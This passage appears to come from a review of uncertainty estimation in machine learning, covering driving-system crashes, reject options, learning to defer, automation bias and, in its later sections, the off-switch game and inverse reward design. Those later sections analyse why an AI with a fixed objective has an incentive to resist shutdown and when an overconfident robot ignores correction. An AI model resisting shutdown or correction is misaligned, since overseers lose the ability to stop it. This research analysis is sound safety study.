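They estimated epistemic uncertainty with 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. Modelling uncertainty made little difference to accuracy. On a standard set of street scenes, the overlap between the predicted and true regions rose from 67.1 percent to 67.4 percent with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2 percent with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5 percent with both. When they discarded the most uncertain pixels, accuracy on the rest improved, and the ranking of pixels was much the same for both kinds of uncertainty.

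The difference appeared when they changed the test data. The table gives average uncertainties for networks trained on street scenes and tested on either other street scenes or pictures of rooms.

| Training data | Test pictures | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the street scenes | Streets | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| All the street scenes | Streets | 0.111 | 1.36 |
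| A quarter of the street scenes | Rooms | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All the street scenes | Rooms | 0.264 | 11.8 |

With four times as much training data, epistemic uncertainty about streets fell by 31 percent. It was nearly nine times as high for pictures of rooms as for streets. Aleatoric uncertainty also more than doubled on the rooms, so the results only partly support Kendall and Gal's conclusion that it does not reveal unfamiliar inputs. In a separate experiment on estimating distances, aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant on unfamiliar scenes, while epistemic uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87.

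That experiment also showed that a fixed alarm threshold would be hard to set. A network trained on a quarter of the distance data had an epistemic uncertainty of 7.73 on familiar scenes, more than the fully trained network had on unfamiliar ones. Developers would have to choose a new threshold every time they retrained the network.

Speed was a more immediate obstacle. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process one image, and the 50 passes often made it 50 times slower. At that speed, one image would take 7.5 seconds, longer than the seven seconds for which NHTSA thought the Williston truck must have been visible. Kendall and Gal wrote that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the crash, but they left finding a real-time method for epistemic uncertainty to future research. They recommended aleatoric uncertainty for large datasets and real-time uses, even though they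 thought epistemic uncertainty was necessary for unfamiliar cases, such as the trailer.

### Warnings before a crash in a simulator

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, asked whether uncertainty rises before a crash. They replaced the three-stage pipeline with a single network that turned each camera image into a steering angle, and had it drive a simulated car at about 15 mph. One version chose among 200 steering ranges, each a quarter of a degree wide, and crashed at most about once per lap. An ordinary desktop computer could run 128 dropout passes on each image and keep up with the simulator, which sent about six images per second.

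The best warning signal was mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes. It peaked between 1.17 and 5.17 seconds before the recorded crashes. With a threshold chosen for crashes three seconds ahead, it gave a warning before 73 percent of them. It also did so in 28 percent of the cases where no crash followed, often enough that a person would soon stop paying attention to it.

When a network predicted the steering angle as a single number, the spread of its predictions was higher for a dangerous angle than for a safe one only 64 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for mutual information in the other network. Michelmore and colleagues thought that three seconds might be enough time for appropriate action. A car travels 20 metres in that time at 15 mph, but almost 100 metres at the speed of the Williston crash, and it needs about 80 of those metres to brake. The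 researchers planned to test at higher speeds and on real data.

The following year, some of the same researchers used uncertainty to control the car. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) began with an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the plausible settings of the weights may steer left and half may steer right, so averaging them would steer the car straight into the obstacle. They therefore measured "decision confidence", the share of settings whose steering angle is close to the chosen one. Steering straight in this example would have a decision confidence of zero.

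Their system responded in steps:

- If confidence was at least 0.7 but mutual information was high, the car slowed down.
- If confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, it slowed down and alerted the operator.
- If confidence was below 0.6, it braked and told the operator to take over.

In the test, the simulated car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Under unfamiliar conditions, it crashed in every run without the warning system and stayed safe in 90 percent of runs with it. Under the conditions it had trained on, the car was always safe and never asked the operator to take over, so the warning system did not interfere with driving there. The margin of error was 5 percentage points.

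Of these driving studies, this one best supports the safety argument, because the uncertainty led to an action that prevented crashes. But the test was favourable, because the researchers first watched how uncertainty behaved as the car approached the obstacle and then chose thresholds to match. A developer cannot do this for a hazard that nobody has thought of. The statistical guarantee also covers only the simulated conditions, however many simulations the developer runs.

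A second experiment, without the warning system, measured how well cars drove around a roundabout after training only in clear weather at noon. The car with Monte Carlo dropout was the only one to score perfectly in its training conditions. It was safe 87 percent of the time across the other conditions without rain, but only 58 percent when rain was included. A car using mean-field variational inference was safe 91 percent of the time across all weather conditions. Michelmore and colleagues suggested collecting more training data wherever simulated safety was low, which may be a more dependable use of such tests than setting alarm thresholds.

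### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Tesla, this car detected her before the collision. The main official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The radar on Uber's self-driving car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes how the software then alternated for about five seconds between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each label came with an assumption about how the object would move. When the software classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane in the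 same direction as the car.

According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the investigation, the system also discarded its record of her movement each time it changed her label, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes. The software could have used that movement to predict her path without identifying what she was.

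This is close to the failure McAllister and colleagues had described the year before. The changing labels were evidence of uncertainty, but the prediction stage received one label at a time and treated it as certain. If perception had passed on probabilities for all the labels, and prediction had kept her earlier positions, the car would have had several seconds to slow down.

Passing on probabilities would not have fixed everything, though, because the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. Herzberg was not near one, so the correct label had a probability of zero, which would have stayed zero through the rest of the pipeline. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The guarantees for KWIK learners and Bayesian guardrails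 fail for the same reason when the true hypothesis is missing from the set.

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms. Like Tesla, which required both sensors to agree, Uber had decided that a doubtful hazard should not trigger the brakes and relied on a person to deal with it.

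Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this estimate after its engineers had studied the crash.

### Handing over to a driver who is not watching

The operator in the Uber test car was watching a video on a phone. METRO Magazine reports that the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the immediate cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing cause. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car to one.

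McAllister and colleagues had imagined an alarm that sounds when a car cannot determine what to do, so that the passenger takes control. This resembles referring a scan to a doctor, except that the passenger has to work out what is happening while the car is moving, whereas the doctor can examine the scan from the start and take time over it.

Most of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed developed in less than three or four seconds. Even an alarm that sounded the moment the danger appeared would have left a distracted driver very little time to look up and react, though the car might still have had time to brake automatically. An uncertainty estimate is therefore more useful if the car responds by slowing down, as it did in the 2019 simulator study, than if it only alerts a person.

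Designers also cannot assume that the driver is paying attention. The NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. During the Williston driver's last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings, and he touched the wheel often enough to keep it running. The NTSB concluded that pressure on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Tesla later shortened the intervals between warnings and temporarily disabled automatic steering for drivers who needed too many.

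Improving the automation can make this problem worse. Drivers have a reason to stay alert if the car needs help every ten minutes, but few will be watching when a car needs help only once a year.

One way to avoid a sudden handover is to keep the driver steering all the time. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) proposed combining the driver's steering with a network's, in proportions that depend on the network's uncertainty. The network learned from more than seven hours of driving in a Toyota Prius. It was less certain in tight turns, which were rare in the data, so the driver would have more control there. The experiments tested the network's predictions, not how people behaved when they shared the steering with it. The scheme also still needs a driver, so it gives up the main attraction of a self-driving car.

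### Standards since the crashes

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures like the one at Williston, where the equipment worked as its designers intended. It addresses hazards that arise because a design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles. Under these standards, manufacturers can use uncertainty estimates in their safety arguments but do not have to build the Bayesian pipeline that McAllister and colleagues proposed.

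United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane while the driver does something else. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency procedure, such as stopping. During that time it has to keep driving, even if it requested the handover because it can no longer interpret its surroundings. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires driver-assistance systems to check whether the driver is looking at the road as well as holding the wheel.

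## Rejecting inputs and handing decisions to people, 2016–2019

Systems that refer scans to a doctor or hand control of a car to its driver need a rule for when to stop relying on the model. Chao Chow derived such a rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970, long before deep learning, for machines that recognise printed characters. Researchers in this statistical tradition call abstention a "reject option".

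### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $d$, perhaps for a doctor's time. If the most probable label has probability $p_{\max}$, answering with it costs $1-p_{\max}$ on average. Rejecting is cheaper when

$$1-p_{\max} > d, \quad\text{or}\quad p_{\max} < 1-d.$$

If an error is five times as bad as a rejection, $d$ is 0.2 and the model should answer only when its top probability is at least 80 percent. If an error is a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 percent.

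No other rule has a lower expected cost, provided that the probabilities fall on the correct side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when $d$ is 0.2 it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent, because both are above the threshold of 80 percent. But the dog website gave beagle 94 percent before temperature scaling, so it would answer, and 74 percent afterwards, so it would reject the same photograph.

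Overconfidence makes Chow's rule accept too many predictions. Suppose a website makes 100 predictions at 90 percent confidence and gets 30 wrong. With $d = 0.2$, the rule accepts all 100, for a total penalty of 30, when rejecting them all would have given a penalty of 20. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities "impossible in practice". According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues had shown that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate, and had proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can correct for a network that is overconfident about huskies in particular. But developers need labelled examples to set the thresholds, and they have none for inputs they didn't foresee.

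### Rejection as a safe failure

In January 2016, five months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, IBM researcher Kush Varshney made rejection part of a general account of safety in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. Varshney defined safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown, for example because the training data came from the wrong distribution or included no cases like the present one.

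Standard training deals only with risk, because it minimises an average penalty over the training examples. Varshney thought this was enough for choosing how much to compress a video stream, where errors do little harm and developers can test on millions of users, but not for decisions about medical diagnosis, loans or prison sentences. A classifier used on a handful of patients may do much worse on them than it does on average.

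One way engineers already made systems safer was to ensure that a failure does no harm. A fuse, for example, cuts the current before a wire overheats. Varshney regarded the reject option as the machine-learning equivalent, since the model signals that it can't predict reliably and a person examines the case.

Varshney also warned that low confidence, the usual trigger for rejection, could fail. Classifiers are normally least confident near the boundary between two classes. This makes sense where there are plenty of training examples, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where there are none, the boundary's position depends on the designer's choice of model, and Varshney called distance from it "fairly meaningless". He recommended that a person always examine a rare combination of features, however confident the model is.

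The comparison with a fuse holds only where stopping is harmless. A car that rejects a camera image is still moving, so whether the rejection is a safe failure depends on what happens next. Varshney's paper has little about that beyond a human operator stepping in. A longer version written with Homa Alemzadeh, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), kept the same definition and strategies.

### Dietterich's insects and letters

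Detecting rare inputs was the harder part of Varshney's advice. Dietterich took up the problem in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He built the address around the known and unknown unknowns of his grant project. When a program is designed to distinguish ten diseases, uncertainty about which of them a patient has is a known unknown, which Chow's rule handles well, while a disease outside those ten is an unknown unknown.

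Dietterich argued that designers can't avoid the problem by modelling everything. Nobody can list every condition for a car to start, down to there being no potato in the tailpipe. Even if somebody could, learning such a complex model would take an enormous amount of data.

His laboratory had trained a vision system to recognise 54 groups of freshwater insects, which biologists count to monitor the health of streams. It was accurate on test images of those groups. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the system would have assigned each of these to one of the 54 groups. The team tried rejecting low-confidence predictions. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 percent of the insects it should have recognised and accepted more than 20 percent of the novel objects.

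Suppose a sample holds 900 familiar insects and 100 novel objects. At a 20 percent error rate for both groups, the system would send 180 familiar insects and 80 novel objects to an expert, and it would count the other 20 novel objects as insects. The expert would have to look at 260 items, most of which the system could have handled. Dietterich called the error rate "unacceptably high".

He therefore used a separate anomaly score, as in his grant project, and gave the classifier only the inputs that passed. The team tested the isolation forest on a standard collection of letters, with A and B as the familiar classes and C to Z as novel ones. It did better than conformal prediction, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5 percent of the novel letters. If one letter in a hundred were novel, about 98 percent of the alarms would be false.

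The problem is easier if a system can wait and compare its latest inputs with an earlier batch to look for a change in the distribution. On the dog website, this would detect the arrival of winter after some delay, but it would not identify an individual cat.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Chow's rule requires a figure for $d$, the penalty for rejecting an input, which is often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the example of disengaging a car's autopilot. They instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate, and tried to have the classifier answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.

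A selective classifier has two parts. The classifier $f$ gives a label, and the selection function $g$ is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of $g$, and the selective risk is the error rate on the answered inputs:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\big]}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

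Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm takes a trained network and a fresh set of labelled examples, sorts the examples by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold that is demonstrably safe. For each candidate threshold, it counts the mistakes among the accepted examples and calculates the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. A network with a true error rate of 2 percent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making no mistakes on 342 examples. If a network makes none, the developers can be 99.9 percent confident that its error rate is below 2 percent. Because the algorithm tries several thresholds, it needs somewhat stronger evidence for each.

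One ImageNet experiment set a maximum error rate of 2 percent, to be met with 99.9 percent confidence. When an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses, a standard network could meet this target by classifying 59 percent of the test images and rejecting the rest. Its error rate on the images it classified was 1.9 percent. When only the first guess counted, it could classify 26 percent. On a simpler ten-class dataset, a network that was about 94 percent accurate overall could guarantee 99 percent accuracy on 79 percent of the images.

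The ordinary softmax output was good enough for rejecting inputs, because the method uses confidence only to rank them. On ImageNet at 60 percent coverage, its error rate was 10 percent, compared with more than 20 percent for Monte Carlo dropout. Leibig and colleagues had found that Monte Carlo dropout did better on photographs of the retina, so neither score is reliably better. *SelectiveNet* (2019) trained the classifier and the selection function together, and made fewer errors than selection by either score at most levels of coverage.

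Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Suppose the dog website answers 60 percent of dog photographs and gets 2 percent of those answers wrong. Now suppose a tenth of the uploads are cats, and half of the cats score above the threshold. Out of 1,000 uploads, the website answers 540 dogs, getting about 11 wrong, and 50 cats, getting all of them wrong. Its error rate rises to about 10 percent. KWIK learning's guarantee survives any change in the inputs, but it requires the hypothesis set to contain a correct hypothesis. Selective classification doesn't have that requirement, which is why it works with ordinary networks, but it gives no protection against the distributional shift that worried the safety researchers.

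### Learning to defer

Rejection rules treat the person who receives the case as a fixed cost. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel objected that this person also makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some cases than on others. Their *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, introduced "learning to defer". The model learns to minimise the errors of the whole system:

$$\text{total penalty} = \sum_{\text{answered } i} M_i \;+ \sum_{\text{deferred } i} D_i$$

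Here $M_i$ is the penalty for the model's prediction on case $i$, and $D_i$ is the penalty for the person's decision. Replacing $D_i$ with a constant gives ordinary rejection. Madras and colleagues proved that handing decisions to a person is equivalent to ordinary rejection when the person does equally well on every case.

Their example was a model that detects melanoma and is often wrong about a form without pigment. A rejection rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the model should keep them. Suppose there are 100 lesions of each of two types, with these error rates, and that $d$ is 0.2:

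| Type of lesion | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pigment | 30% | 40% | Doctor | Model |
| With pigment | 10% | 2% | Model | Doctor |

The model alone makes 40 errors. Chow's rule sends the doctor 100 cases on which the doctor makes more errors than the model, raising the total to 50. Learning to defer lowers the total to 32 and takes the same amount of the doctor's time. The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a judge is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to the judge less often on that group's cases.

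Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. A second classifier with extra information simulated the judge. In one test, they made it unreliable by reversing 30 percent of its decisions about younger defendants. Compared with a rejecting model, the deferring model sent the simulated judge more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the combined system was more accurate at every rate of deferral. The best combinations also outperformed either the model or the simulated judge alone.

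This improves on Chow's rule for familiar kinds of cases. It helps less with unfamiliar ones, because the model uses past decisions to learn where people do better, and there are no past decisions for an input unlike any seen before. The simulated judge also behaved the same way regardless of how many cases it received or what information it had about the model.

### Tired reviewers and false alarms

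People's accuracy depends on their workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites evidence that the share of positive cases radiologists find falls from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive mammograms. A model that finds 72 percent should therefore hand cases to radiologists early in a session and keep similar ones later.

Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass questions to experts, with a penalty for deferring that depends on how busy the experts are. In Chow's rule, this means that $d$ rises as the queue grows, so the model should answer questions it would otherwise have passed on. This is sensible under normal conditions but dangerous after a distributional shift, because many inputs may look uncertain at once, making the queue longest when the model is least reliable.

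If the detector resembles Dietterich's, most of the cases it defers will turn out to be harmless. Hospitals have long experience of alarms that are mostly false or unimportant. Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, and more than 80 percent require no action. Nurses become desensitised and respond late or not at all. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on newer, wearable monitors, 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, and some staff had switched the alarms off.

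The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished overload, when people have too much to process, from desensitisation, when they have seen the same alert too often. Fewer deferrals would help with both, but would also leave more of the model's errors without human review.

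### Trusting the model too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists went from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Wrong suggestions were probably much more common than in a working product, but the experiment shows that expertise only partly protects against automation bias.

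*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people are less able to catch the failures of highly accurate automation, so a better model does not remove the problem. Selective classification may even make it worse, because it aims to make the answers that aren't rejected more accurate. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how the problem could combine with distributional shift: a usually reliable system is given an unfamiliar scan and confidently reports a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician stops looking. If the system is also known for referring cases when it is unsure, the clinician has even more reason to trust it when it doesn't refer one.

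### What people do with deferred cases

Most evaluations of deferral combine a model's predictions with decisions that people made earlier, without the model. This assumes that people would decide the same way if the model had handed them the case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this assumption on camera-trap photographs from the Serengeti, some of which contained animals. They showed 198 people 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right on half of them.

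People were right 58.4 percent of the time with no information about the model and 61.9 percent when told that it had deferred, perhaps because they looked harder. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. On the photographs the model got wrong, they were right only 41.9 percent of the time when they saw the prediction alone, and about half the time otherwise, which is no better than guessing. People therefore had difficulty with many of the same photographs as the model, and deferral works only if people can classify the photographs that the model finds difficult. The participants were not experts, and Bondi and colleagues did not expect the exact pattern to carry over to other tasks.

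Telling people that an AI system has deferred to them can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The AI system made a separate prediction for each of three causes. Under selective prediction, it hid its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table compares treatment decisions for the conditions where the prediction was wrong or hidden.

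| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment, which may be more dangerous for these patients. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. Missed treatment rose even though the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, a far better method than any real uncertainty score could provide. In an exploratory comparison, it rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had. Training may help, though the two groups also differed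 in other ways.

The mix of deferred cases matters too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays in which one class made up about 3 percent of the training data. When the methods deferred 10 percent of all cases, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the rare class. That is partly what a good method should do, since the model saw few rare cases in training. But it means that the reviewer sees a higher proportion of rare cases than the full set contains.

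Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62 percent when nine in ten were smooth. The result was similar when the other class was the common one. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers, as students do in multiple-choice tests. They suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. Airport screeners tend to make the opposite mistake and miss rare items, so a reviewer's errors would be hard to predict without testing the actual task.

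Abstention also affects how people treat the answers a model does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made financial decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or withheld it on two of eight tasks. On the last two tasks, where everyone received advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted it 53.3 percent of the time if the adviser had sometimes abstained and 38.2 percent if it never had. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often if the adviser had sometimes abstained (68.1 percent compared with 73.4), though that difference could be due to chance.

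The self-described experts reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes abstained, which may explain why they were more willing to listen. The adviser abstained at random, so its abstentions carried no information about its reliability. Its advice was always sound, so experts could only gain by being more receptive to it. A real model that abstains when uncertain will still give some wrong advice, and the experiment did not test whether experts would accept more of that too.

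## Uncertainty about the objective as a reason to accept correction, 2016–2019

A classifier that refers a scan to a doctor is unsure what the scan shows, but a machine can also be unsure what people want. For example, a cleaning robot might find a stack of papers on the floor and correctly recognise them as last year's invoices. Whether to throw them away depends on what the owner wants, so a better camera would not help the robot decide.

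From 2016, a group at Berkeley used uncertainty about the objective as an argument for oversight. In its agenda, MIRI had called for systems that consult people when the training data leave the goal unclear. The Berkeley researchers asked why a capable system would accept the answer, particularly if the answer was to switch it off.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to value survival, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Stuart Russell summarized this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this problem with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*.

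A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$ and the robot doesn't, but the robot aims to do what is best for the person. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when its value $U$ is positive, so waiting for the person's decision is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average. If the robot decides alone, it can expect at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth $0.8\times 10-0.2\times 20=4$ on average. If the robot waits, the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm, so waiting is worth $0.8\times 10=8$.

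Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision gives the robot information about $U$. If the switch were triggered by something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, a shutdown would provide no such information, and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

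Uncertainty alone is not enough either. A robot that can't learn any more about its objective behaves exactly as if the average of the possible objectives were the true one, so in this example it would act, with an expected value of 4.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.8\times 10\,(1-e)-0.2\times 20\,e = 8-12e.$$

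This falls to 4 when $e$ is one third. With a less reliable person, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

Their own model of human error assumes people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a higher $\beta$ means the person is less rational. At $\beta=10$, the person in the example blocks the good action 27 percent of the time but allows the bad one only 12 percent of the time, and waiting is worth 5.4. At $\beta=20$, waiting is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found the robot's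 choice depends on only five statistics.

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be for the robot to prefer waiting. If the robot puts the probability of the good outcome at 99 percent, acting is worth 9.7 by its own estimate, and waiting is worth more only if the person errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Suppose the true probability is still 80 percent and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The robot acts and earns 4 on average, when waiting would have earned 6.8.

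The argument that a robot unsure of its objective will accept correction requires the robot to be well calibrated, as a medical classifier must be. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot made artificially unsure defers to people more readily and produces less value. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. Calibration is also harder to check for judgments about goals than for labels on photographs, because developers would need many cases in which they already knew what people wanted.

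### A reward function as evidence

One way to get suitable uncertainty about the objective is to consider what the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt paths. The robot later comes to lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and following the function literally would take it into the lava.

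The proposed remedy is to treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she tends to choose functions that produce good behaviour in the environment she was designing for:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights she wrote down, $w^*$ is the set she really wants, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe the route $\xi$ that a robot following $\tilde w$ would take in training, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. No training route crosses lava, so the weight she really wants on lava has no effect on this probability. The robot can therefore infer something from her function about the weight she wants on grass, but not about the weight she wants on lava.

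Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and a detour scores −2. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would drive across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each route by the worst of the plausible weights. Crossing then scores −10 and the detour −2, so the combination of uncertainty and pessimistic planning makes the robot go round.

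"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps with lava on 5 percent of the test squares. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a feature for each type of terrain, and it still did well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava feature. It did much worse when the reward function used the output of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier labelled some lava squares as target. Those labels removed the evidence that the terrain was new, so an ordinary perception error can prevent uncertainty about the objective from making the robot cautious.

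The pessimistic robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method requires the true reward to be among the candidates. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of them would express Alice's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key improvement. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up this idea.

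### Choosing what to ask

For many tasks nobody can write even a rough reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. They trained a network called a reward model to predict the choices, while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. If the model gives two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

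$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

Totals of 3 and 2 give 73 percent. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. They generated ten times as many pairs as people would see and picked those on which the models' predictions varied most. If the models give a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that a person will prefer the first clip, that pair is chosen ahead of one for which all three give 50 percent.

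"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained an agent using people's comparisons of clips of its behaviour, and selected the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this selection method performed worse than random choice. The paper called it a crude approximation and said it would be better to estimate how much each answer would improve the agent. Models may disagree strongly about clips that hardly matter to the task.

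Continued human feedback during training was also important. When people judged clips only at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Its behaviour had come to differ from what people had seen in the clips.

The agent maximised the average of the three models' rewards. Disagreement between the models affected which questions people answered, but it did not make the agent cautious or give it a reason to accept a shutdown. This use of uncertainty was much more modest than the one proposed in the off-switch game. Researchers continued to use disagreement to choose questions, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout for this purpose.

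### When uncertainty stops producing deference

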